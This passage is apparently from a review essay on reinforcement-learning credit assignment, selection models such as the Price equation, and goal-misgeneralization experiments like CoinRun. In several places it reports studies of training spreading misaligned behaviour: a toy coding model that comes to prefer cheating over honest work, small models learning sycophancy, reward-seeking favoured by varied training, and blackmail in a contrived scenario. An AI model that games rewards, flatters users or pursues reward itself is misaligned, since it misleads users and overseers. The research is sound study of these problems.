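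Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, each action gets credit only for the error that immediately follows it. With λ = 1, the critic's later predictions all cancel, and the advantage is the actual return minus V(sₜ).

Suppose an agent picks up a key at step 1, and the key earns it a reward of 1 at step 10. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, the only nonzero error is at step 10. That is nine steps after the agent picks up the key, so picking it up gets a credit of (γλ)⁹. This is 0.914 if γλ is 0.99, 0.387 if γλ is 0.9, and 0.002 if γλ is 0.5. The action at step 10 gets a credit of 1 in all three cases, even if the agent was just taking one more step down a corridor.

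An accurate critic changes this. Suppose the agent takes the key in half of its episodes, always gets the reward if it has the key, and never gets it otherwise. Let γ be 1. The critic predicts 0.5 before the choice and 1 as soon as the agent has the key, so the error at step 1 is 0.5. The later errors are zero because everything then goes as predicted. Taking the key therefore gets a credit of 0.5 and the actions in the corridor get none, whatever the value of λ. Leaving the key behind gets −0.5.

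Most critics are somewhere in between. Suppose one predicts 0.5, whether or not the agent has the key, until the agent tries a door at step 8. It then predicts 1 if the door opens and 0 if it stays shut. With λ = 0, picking up the key gets no credit. Trying the door gets 0.5 when the agent has the key and −0.5 when it doesn't, which averages to zero. So nothing trains the agent to take the key, even though the reward depends only on that. With λ = 0.9, picking up the key gets 0.24, and with λ = 1 it gets the full 0.5.

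Harutyunyan and colleagues built a test like this, in which the agent's first choice decides the ending but the states in between all look the same. A method that used its critic's estimate three steps after the choice failed to learn, while one that used complete returns learned but performed worse as the researchers added random rewards along the way.

This trade-off explains why engineers usually pick an intermediate λ. Schulman and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged robot walked best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. They emphasise that the two parameters have different effects, even though the formula multiplies them. A γ below 1 biases the update away from total reward however accurate the critic is, while a λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate.

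### When an "unbiased" choice decides the outcome

GAE subtracts V(sₜ) as a baseline, a reference level for judging outcomes. A baseline that depends only on the state does not change the average update. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard short proof. The action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The baseline multiplies that sum, so it contributes zero on average.

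The choice of baseline doesn't change the average update, but it can change what an agent learns in a single run. Suppose an agent can go left or right and receives a reward of 1 either way. It goes left with probability sigmoid(w), starting from w = 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. With a baseline of 1, the advantage is always zero, so the agent stays undecided. With a baseline of 0, the advantage is always 1, so whatever the agent tries becomes more likely. Going left once raises w by 0.25 and the probability of going left to 0.56. Going right would have lowered w by the same amount, so the average change is zero, as the proof requires. But as with the irrelevant moves in the decision tree, the changes need not cancel in a single run, and chance will eventually give this agent a strong preference for one side, even though both agents always earn the maximum reward.

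A baseline can even cause an agent to settle on a worse action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained agents to choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The agents initially chose the best action less than 1% of the time. They compared two baselines that make the updates equally noisy, one 0.5 above the level that minimises noise and the other 0.5 below it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best action, but some runs with the lower one settled on the action with a reward of 0.7. When the baseline is low, even a mediocre reward can exceed it and make the action more likely, so the agent commits to whatever it tried early on.

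In a simpler test with two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues set the baseline to −1, so even a reward of 0 counted as better than expected. Depending on the step size, the agent ended up choosing the action with a reward of 0 in 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs.

These results come from natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes when the agent takes a rare action. Chung and colleagues prove that agents trained with ordinary policy gradient do reach the better of two actions. They also prove that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy if the agent keeps sampling every action often enough. The baseline therefore causes harm partly by changing what the agent later experiences, and the effect would probably be much smaller if both agents were trained on the same varied recordings.

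*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy with the usual baseline, the expected reward in the current state. The baseline helps mainly by making the updates less aggressive. This contradicts the standard explanation that baselines help by reducing noise, since the noise has no upper limit with or without one.

### Hints that cancel out

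Engineers sometimes add extra rewards to help an agent learn. Potential-based shaping does this without changing the best policy, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 for discounted reward. The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1 and a potential of 0.5 beside a door, the agent gets 0.5 for walking up to the door and loses 0.5 for walking away, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot change.

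A little algebra shows what shaping does to credit. With the extra reward, the temporal-difference error becomes

rₜ + γ[V(sₜ₊₁) + Φ(sₜ₊₁)] − [V(sₜ) + Φ(sₜ)],

which is the error that a critic predicting V + Φ would have produced without shaping. Adding a hint is therefore equivalent to giving the critic a different opinion to begin with. If the hint says that the door is good, and the critic has not yet learned anything, early updates with a low λ will strengthen walking to the door whether or not the agent has the key. The critic eventually learns to cancel the hint. If training stops before then, the agent may keep going to the door for no reason.

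### Credit by comparison with other answers

For a language model, a critic is expensive, since it is typically another model of similar size. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of a long answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a way to do without one. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets the advantage

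Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) receives its answer's advantage, so a mistake in the correct answer that the model later fixed also gets 1.73. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. The original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, which introduces a bias.

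Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what each part of GRPO's advantage formula does when answers are simply right or wrong. Subtracting the group's mean is harmless, because it amounts to comparing each answer with the average of the others and shrinking the result by a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. If k of G answers are correct, the size of the update for that question is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G with the division, and to the square of that number without it. The division therefore gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than they would get without it. In large groups, GRPO increases 2 arcsin √p for each question, where p is the chance of a correct answer, instead of p.

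This changes the best policy only if questions compete, so that getting better at one means getting worse at another. Suppose a model must settle for one of two policies. The first solves question A 60% of the time and question B 2% of the time. The second solves A 50% of the time and B 10% of the time. The first has the higher average accuracy, 31% against 30%, but GRPO favours the second, which totals 2.21 by GRPO's measure against 2.06 for the first. If the model could improve on each question without affecting the other, answering everything correctly would be best by both measures. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size, which is reasonable when questions do not compete.

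When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Bay and Yearick calculated that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 maths problems. A strategy the model almost never tries will therefore get almost no credit, however well it would score.

The division can have a larger effect if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a bonus for diverse answers, under which training should settle on a mixture of two answers. With groups of four, the theory predicted that the probability of one answer would settle at 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A trained model with nine billion parameters ended up at 0.695, within 0.01 of the prediction with the division. The setting was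 narrow, and the paper measured only how often the model gave each answer in training, not what it would do elsewhere.

### Did the action make a difference?

Discounts, traces and group averages never ask whether a particular action mattered. Several other methods try to measure that more directly.

Hindsight credit assignment, proposed by Harutyunyan and colleagues, compares the policy's probability for an action, π(a | s), with h, the probability that the agent took that action given that it later reached the rewarded state. The method weights the reward by h/π − 1 when it estimates the action's advantage. In the key example, the agent takes the key half of the time, but it took the key in every episode that reached the reward. For taking the key, h/π is 2 and the weight is 1. For leaving the key, h is 0 and the weight is −1. Since half of the episodes are rewarded, the advantages average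 0.5 and −0.5, the same as with an accurate critic. If the agent sidestepped left or right in the corridor, you can't infer which way it went from the fact that it got the reward, so h/π is 1 and the sidestep gets no credit.

The method also updates actions that the agent did not take, such as leaving the key in this example. But it needs good estimates of h, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described learning them from limited data as still an open question. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids training a separate estimator by putting the outcome into a language model's prompt and checking how much probability the model then assigns to each earlier action. The credit therefore depends partly on how the model already links actions to outcomes. If it wrongly treated a polite greeting as a cause of the reward,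 the greeting would get extra credit.

Other methods try to separate skill from luck. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) imagine Alice, who plays a soccer match badly but wins because her teammate Megan, a stranger, turns out to be excellent. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and Alice expected even odds, then the baseline is 0 and all of her actions get an advantage of 1, including her mistakes. Their baseline also uses what Alice has since learned about Megan. With such a strong teammate the expected result is close to 1, so Alice's advantage drops to nearly zero. The average update stays the same and the noise in the advantage does not increase, as long as the added information does not depend on Alice's own action. If it did, the baseline could subtract the effect of her good play as well as her luck.

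*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides credit according to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among contributors. Suppose a reward of 1 requires two correct choices in a row, and the agent makes each correctly half of the time. The expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5 after the first correct choice and to 1 after the second, so ordinary advantages give the choices 0.25 and 0.5. The Shapley method replaces one choice with whatever the agent typically does, which lowers the expected reward by 0.5, and then replaces the other, which lowers it by another 0.25. Averaging over the two possible orders of replacement gives each choice 0.375.

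Both methods assign a total of 0.75, and Li and colleagues prove that their redistribution preserves the best policy. But during training, the Shapley rule would strengthen the earlier choice more than ordinary advantages would. Li and colleagues tested their method only in small environments, where they measured how quickly it learned and how accurately it assigned credit. They did not examine whether agents trained in these two ways would later value different things.

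### From credit to goals

We can derive from the equations which actions training will strengthen, but not which computation will produce them. In the key example, a rule for picking up keys, a rule for picking up shiny objects and a plan for opening the door all lead to the same action at step 1, so they receive the same advantage A. Better temporal credit would keep training from strengthening actions in the corridor by mistake, but it wouldn't favor any of these three over the others.

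Most of the proofs also concern exact averages, or policies with a separate entry for each state. In a neural network, an update for one state changes behaviour in others, as in the example where the agent learned to earn −99. How far the change spreads depends on what the network has already learned, which the formulas for A don't include.

Even for discounting, which gives the clearest prediction about behaviour, it is uncertain what goal the agent has learned. Suppose an agent is trained with γ = 0.85, always choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after ten steps, until it reliably takes the 1. It may have learned to weigh rewards against delays, or it may have learned only to take the 1. An experimenter could test this by switching off further training and varying the delay. An agent that had learned to discount at the training rate would wait up to six steps for the 3 and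 take the 1 if the delay were longer. An agent that had learned only to take the 1 would do so even when the 3 was one step away.

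## Selection models that predict which traits spread in training

Selection models track how common a trait is in a model's outputs during training, without specifying which computation produced those outputs. They treat everything the model might write as a population, in which each update makes some members more common and others rarer. The trait can be any measurable property, such as a closing pleasantry, a habit of agreeing with the user or a passage of reasoning about the grader.

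### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a training update.

Let Pr(x, a) be the probability that prompt x comes up and the model gives answer a, and let s(x, a) measure how much of the trait that pair has. The trait level T is the average of s. An update multiplies each pair's probability by some factor ω(x, a), so a pair with ω = 1.2 has become 20% more likely. The probabilities still sum to 1 afterwards, which means that ω averages 1 under the old probabilities. Writing E for that average, the new trait level is E[ωs], and the change is

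ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

This covariance is positive when the pairs with more of the trait tend to be the ones that the update made more likely. If the update also changes the scores themselves, by Δs, there is a second term:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

The second term is zero for any trait measured from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured in a network's internal activity, since training may change how the network represents an idea.

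Suppose a model chooses the right method for a maths problem half the time. It ends with "I hope this helps" 80% of the time after the right method and 20% of the time after the wrong one, so half of all answers contain the phrase. An update then makes each answer that uses the right method 1.2 times as likely and each answer that uses the wrong method 0.8 times as likely. The phrase now appears in 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 56% of answers, even though it had no effect on the grade. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

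More precise temporal credit would not stop the phrase from spreading. A perfect critic would give all the credit to the choice of method and none to the phrase, but the phrase would still rise to 56%, because the model would choose the right method more often and would still add the phrase 80% of the time when it did. Giving the whole answer the same credit, as GRPO does, mostly adds noise, because the method has already determined the reward by the time the model reaches the phrase.

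### Testing the equation on small models

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so no experiment can refute it. Experiments can show whether researchers can estimate those terms from samples and how far unrewarded traits move in practice.

Soubki and colleagues began with a tabular policy, which stores separate probabilities for every prompt, using 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Every action had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and some actions also carried a trait that did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common if it tended to accompany high quality and rarer if it tended to accompany low quality. The reward and the credit rule stayed the same throughout. With only 8,192 prompt-action pairs, the researchers could compute the covariance exactly, so the equation was bound to match.

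They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a set of control runs, each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Only the correct option earned a reward. To measure sycophancy, the team gave the model 512 separate questions in two versions, each with a different wrong suggestion, and calculated how much more often it chose a wrong option when the user had suggested it. A model that ignores suggestions scores 0 and one that always copies them scores 1.

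After 100 updates, the models whose users had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The models from the 10%, 25% and control runs followed almost none. In every condition, the accumulated covariance estimates were within 0.033 of the measured change.

The threshold makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Copying a suggestion that is right half of the time doubles that accuracy, while copying one that is right 25% of the time gains nothing. The model also had at most 16 tokens for its answer, which left little room to work it out. So copying probably helped the model get correct answers, whereas the closing phrase only accompanied them. The result is a good example of how a correct reward function can still produce a proxy goal or habit, but the team varied how reliable the users were, not how credit was assigned.

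Their last test tracked features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it learned to solve grade-school maths problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into more interpretable parts, to get 32,768 features from one layer. Before training, they picked 15 of these features: five most active in correct answers, five most active in wrong ones and five with almost no relation to correctness. They trained only the later layers, so a given text always produced the same features and the second term of the equation was zero.

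Features that had been associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The estimated and measured changes at each update had a correlation of 0.98, which again mostly shows that the estimation worked. The direction of change is more interesting, because the researchers measured each feature's relation to correctness before training began. It was harder to predict from that measurement how much a feature's activity would change. Freezing the early layers also excluded cases in which training changes what a feature represents, and those could be the important ones for an agent's goals.

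### Forecasting from the starting model

Soubki and colleagues need the model from before and after an update to estimate ω. They describe their method as accounting for past changes, not as forecasting. A forecast would also need a rule for predicting ω in future updates.

Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, used such a rule. Its model Beam first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then through reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used measurements taken between the two stages to predict which behaviours would spread during reinforcement learning.

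Suppose a behaviour appears in a share p of the answers to a prompt, and its average reward is g standard deviations higher than that of the other answers. The overall average lies between the two, so under GRPO the behaviour has an average advantage of (1 − p)g and the alternatives have one of −pg. In Reflection AI's model, each batch pushes a behaviour in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage. For the behaviour this is p(1 − p)g, and for the alternatives it is the same amount with the opposite sign. The log-odds of the behaviour, L = log(p/(1 − p)), therefore change at the rate

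dL/dt ≈ 2kg × p(1 − p),

where k is a constant for the whole training recipe. Biologists use similar formulas, called replicator equations, for competing types in a population. A behaviour with a positive g spreads, one with a negative g shrinks, and one with a g of zero stays as common as it was after supervised fine-tuning.

The factor p(1 − p) makes rare behaviours spread slowly at first. If g is constant, the equation implies that a behaviour starting at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 10%.

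Reflection AI estimated p and g from a few dozen groups of scored answers before reinforcement learning, and fitted k to a single completed run. Written for the reward itself, the equation predicts that reward rises in proportion to k times the spread of rewards within a group. Across 318 runs, these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best the model could achieve in several attempts.

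With the same k, the company also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. It used the forecasts to design filters and reward changes that suppressed habits such as unnecessary formatting. These predictions cover far more runs than the experiments of Soubki and colleagues, but they concern traits that a grader can spot in an answer, so they provide little evidence about what the model would pursue in a new situation. The comparisons also changed the reward function, while k included the effects of the learning rate and other training details, so a new credit rule might need a new k or a different equation.

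### How an early lead grows

The Beam equation predicts no change in a trait that makes no difference to reward. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied a case in which training amplifies one of two equally rewarded strategies. Its toy model has three actions, of which the first two earn the same reward and the third earns less. Each action has a score that determines its probability, and ordinary policy gradient updates that score by the action's probability times its advantage.

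Suppose the actions start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the first two actions both have an advantage of 0.5. The first gets an update of 0.15 and the second only 0.1, because the model tries it less often. This widens the first action's lead, which makes the next difference between their updates larger. Geodesic proves that the ratio between the two keeps growing as long as the worse action has any probability left.

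This is compatible with the Beam equation, where a neutral trait is equally common in good and bad answers, so it doesn't predict reward. In Geodesic's example, each of the first two actions earns more than the average of everything else, and they compete to replace the third. Whether training freezes or amplifies a style that the grader ignores therefore depends on whether the style is equally common in successes and failures or belongs to one successful strategy.

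A strategy that earns less reward can spread faster for a while if it starts out more common. Geodesic considered a coding model that earns 0.8 on average by attempting tasks honestly and 1 by cheating. If it starts with 30% honest attempts, 2% cheating and 68% failures, the average reward is 0.26. Honest attempts have a smaller advantage over that average than cheating does (0.54 against 0.74), but they are so much more common that their update is about 11 times as large, so training at first makes the model more honest. Once the model is honest 95% of the time and cheats the other 5%, the average reward is 0.81. Honest attempts now earn less than average, and training starts to favour cheating. With exact updates, the model always ends up cheating if training lasts long enough.

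Real training uses a limited sample of answers, so the outcome depends partly on luck. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with equal chances of two equally good actions ended in very different places, especially with small groups and large steps. Some starting points that led to honest behaviour throughout an exact run led to cheating in some sampled runs. Luck also determines whether a rare behaviour gets any credit, since one that appears in 1% of answers has only an 8% chance of showing up in a group of eight. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same argument about motives, because training can evaluate only the motives that the model tries out.

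Geodesic's last model, which comes closest to the question of values, replaces actions with patterns of thought. One pattern usually fails. Two others succeed equally often in training, but only one still leads the agent to do the task in new situations. The equations are the same as before, so whichever successful pattern starts out more common comes to dominate. The training curves look identical in either case, and only an off-distribution test reveals which pattern dominates. Geodesic cites experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who used supervised fine-tuning to build language models with a known mixture of such patterns and found that reinforcement learning could produce similar results. The mixtures were artificial, and Geodesic stresses that its toy models do not prove that the same happens in ordinary training.

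Other evidence also suggests that starting models matter. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, attribute many safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning. They also find that deleting the training examples that show an unwanted trait often leaves the trait in place. For two traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario, having another model write the answers to a small set of prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts did not. Developers may therefore find it difficult to set the prior before reinforcement learning begins.

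Training the same starting model can also produce many different results. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran GRPO 60 times on Qwen3.5-2B with the same prompts in the same order, and all 60 resulting models differed somewhat. Some claimed to have feelings, and one wrote hyphenated nonsense. But the model graded its own answers, so its reward changed as its personality did. Runs with a fixed reward would probably diverge less.

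### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a toy model, applies similar equations to reward-seeking. In any one training environment, a model either reasons about how to get reward or relies on skills specific to that environment. *Physics of RL* looks for conditions under which reasoning about reward wins even though it starts out rare.

Let p be the share of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning, S the average reward of those attempts and Z the average reward of the rest. The expected reward is then

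R = pS + (1 − p)Z,

and its slope with respect to the log-odds of p is p(1 − p)(S − Z). This is the Beam equation again, with the skill gap S − Z in place of g. The difference is that the gap can change, because both approaches improve with practice at rates that the essay calls their learnability. While reward-seeking is rare, almost all of the practice goes to the local skills.

Suppose p starts at 1%, S at 0.5 and Z at 0.2. The push on reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003. If the local skill follows the same kind of S-shaped learning curve, the push on it is 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.16, more than 50 times as large. Unless the local skill is very hard to learn, it will catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, and reward-seeking will lose its advantage.

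Adding environments can change which traits spread through transfer, which is how far an update in one environment changes behaviour in another. Asking what the grader wants could be useful in two different games, even if knowing the rules of one doesn't help in the other. Suppose half of every update to reward-seeking carries over to each of the other environments, and local skills don't carry over. With 101 environments, the total update to reward-seeking in each one is 1 + 100 × 0.5 = 51 times as large as with a single environment, while the total update to the local skill stays the same.

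The essay defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. In the simulations, plotting critical diversity against the initial share of reward-seeking on logarithmic scales gave a roughly straight line. A rough calculation suggests that this is because the push on reward-seeking, while it is rare, is proportional to its share, so a model that starts with a tenth as much needs about ten times as many environments for reward-seeking to win. The pattern persisted when the environments differed in difficulty and similarity, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

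The result depends mostly on those two conditions. Arithmetic and careful checking also transfer between tasks, and a model that acquires them could close the skill gap without thinking about reward. The toy model also adds transfers together and treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not. Its author warns against taking the details seriously and suggests testing them on small language models in which researchers can measure or set the skill gap, learnability and transfer. Any other motive that helps across many tasks would benefit in the same way as reward-seeking, including the other kinds of fitness-seeker that Redwood Research describes.

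Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) moves from toy models to measurements. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, an AI safety organisation, worked with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research on a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that people who disagree about why a trait spread can check their explanations against data. The team verified the framework across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

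The framework also yields a version of the diversity prediction, in which more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, when compute is held fixed. Without that condition, a model trained on more environments might also have had more training. If the prediction is right, developers face a trade-off, because the varied tasks they use to teach skills that generalise would also favour reward-seeking. But variety is a property of the training data, so a test of this prediction would not show that the credit rule shapes what a model pursues.

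### Where the advantage formula comes in

The Price equation has no separate term for credit assignment, because everything that an update does is already inside ω. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of why models trained on automatically checked answers often settle on a single strategy, opens up that factor. Without its noise terms and one further multiplier, its equation for answer i is

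ω(i) ≈ 1 + α × Σⱼ π(j) × K(i, j) × A(j).

The sum runs over all the answers j the model might give. π(j) is the probability of each answer, A(j) is its advantage, and K(i, j) reflects how similar answers i and j are to the network, and so how much an update on one changes the other. Temporal credit enters through A, and structural credit enters through K. Two answers affect each other only if they depend on some of the same weights. K is the same quantity as transfer in the toy model of reward-seeking, so that model's prediction about varied training depends on structural credit.

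Even with the same reward and starting model, changing how updates spread through the weights can change how the starting model affects the outcome. Natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes for rare actions, changes the log-odds between two answers in proportion to the difference between their advantages. Under this rule, the two equally rewarded actions in Geodesic's exact calculation would keep their original ratio of 3 to 2 throughout training. In the Beam example, a behaviour starting at 1% would take about twice as long to reach 50% as one starting at 10%, instead of eight times as long.

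The formula for the advantage A can determine whether a trait becomes more or less common. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time and an easier one 50% of the time. On the hard question, a habit of trying small cases first is 50 percentage points more common in right answers than in wrong ones, while on the easier question it is 20 points less common in right answers. Suppose also that each answer's probability grows in proportion to its own advantage, with no spillover to other answers. The selection on the habit within a question is then proportional to Cov(A, s). If the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, this covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045 on the hard question and −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.05 on the easier one, so the habit becomes slightly rarer overall.

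GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in a large group is 0.3 for the hard question and 0.5 for the easier one. This changes the two contributions to 0.15 and −0.1, so the habit spreads. An engineer who added the division only to stabilize training would also change which habits the model learns.

Neither Soubki and colleagues nor Geodesic tested this kind of change. Geodesic varied the group size and the learning rate. Soubki and colleagues divided each answer's contribution by its length only in their experiment on internal features, and they never compared two formulas on the same task. Their tabular policy could be used to test the change with little compute. An experimenter could give it hard and easy prompts, with a trait distributed like the habit above, and train one copy with the division and one without. In the early updates, the trait should spread in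 the first copy and become rarer in the second.

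## Experiments on which goal a small agent learns

To find out which goal produces a trait, researchers train small agents in simple games where pursuing a proxy goal also achieves the rewarded one, then change the games so that it no longer does.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations of neural networks misgeneralizing goals, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers used 100,000 different levels so that the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes. When they then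 moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent sometimes got the coin anyway, because the coin was in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent probably did better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall although the coin was to its left.

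When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in testing. The proxy was more persistent in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

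In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. At test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. More accurate temporal credit would not have prevented this. When keys are scarce, each one leads to another reward, so even a perfect critic would give credit for picking it up.

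All of these agents learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method that clips its updates, using γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95 in the advantage estimates. The experiments show that the same reward can produce different goals, depending on the training levels. Because every agent used the same credit-assignment rule, the experiments do not show how a different rule would have affected the goals learned.

### The actor and the critic learned different things

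One of the CoinRun tests bears on how credit shapes a goal, because it examined the critic, which PPO uses to assign credit to the policy. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level and that a visible coin made no noticeable difference, so the critic had learned a proxy too.

They then made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, so an agent that wanted to be where the estimate was highest would have stopped there or come back.

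The update rule suggests why. As the agent approached the wall in training, the critic's rising predictions would have given credit to moving right. Because the agent could never get past the wall, no update trained it to stop there. The actor therefore learned to move in the direction that had usually led to the place the critic valued. This makes an agent's critic an unreliable guide to what the agent will pursue. Moving right might not be a goal by the standard used for rats, since nobody devalued the end of the level to see whether the agent would stop.

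Langosco and colleagues did not vary λ, which controls how much the actor's updates depend on the critic. Varying it would have shown whether the critic's mistake contributed to the actor's.

### Colour, shape and luck

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape.

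Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two objects in this test were not equally visible. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, and in the original mazes this made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. They built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible. This cut the computing time for a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. They started from Langosco and colleagues' code and settings. Within each experiment they kept the credit rule the same and changed only the random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the training levels.

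Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Both groups included agents that navigated well.

This happens because computers store an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. A green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training to an agent that relies on the green channel, but an agent that relies on the red channel can't see it on a black background.

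To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of channel. Some results don't fit this explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel against a black background. They still split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

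Structural credit may explain why the seed matters so much. In the lever agent, two equally strong inputs gained equal weights. In a network with several layers, the gradient for an early layer's weights also depends on the weights in later layers, so a channel that happens to start with a stronger path through the network gets larger updates, which strengthen that path further. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not test this mechanism, and their seeds also changed the training levels, so the initial weights may not be the whole cause.

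Training can also produce very unusual agents. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines on offer were pure red, green or blue. The researchers searched for such outliers, but they tested each agent on 1,000 levels per choice, so these results are unlikely to be flukes of testing.

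### Preferences that follow from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, predicted agents' preferences with considerable success, even though luck can change those preferences so much. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Many of the agents trained in two stages, with a different goal in each, and some of the mazes contained a distractor that earned no reward. Brown and Young then gave every agent 276 choices between two objects, including colours and shapes that had never been goals, and ran 100 episodes for each choice.

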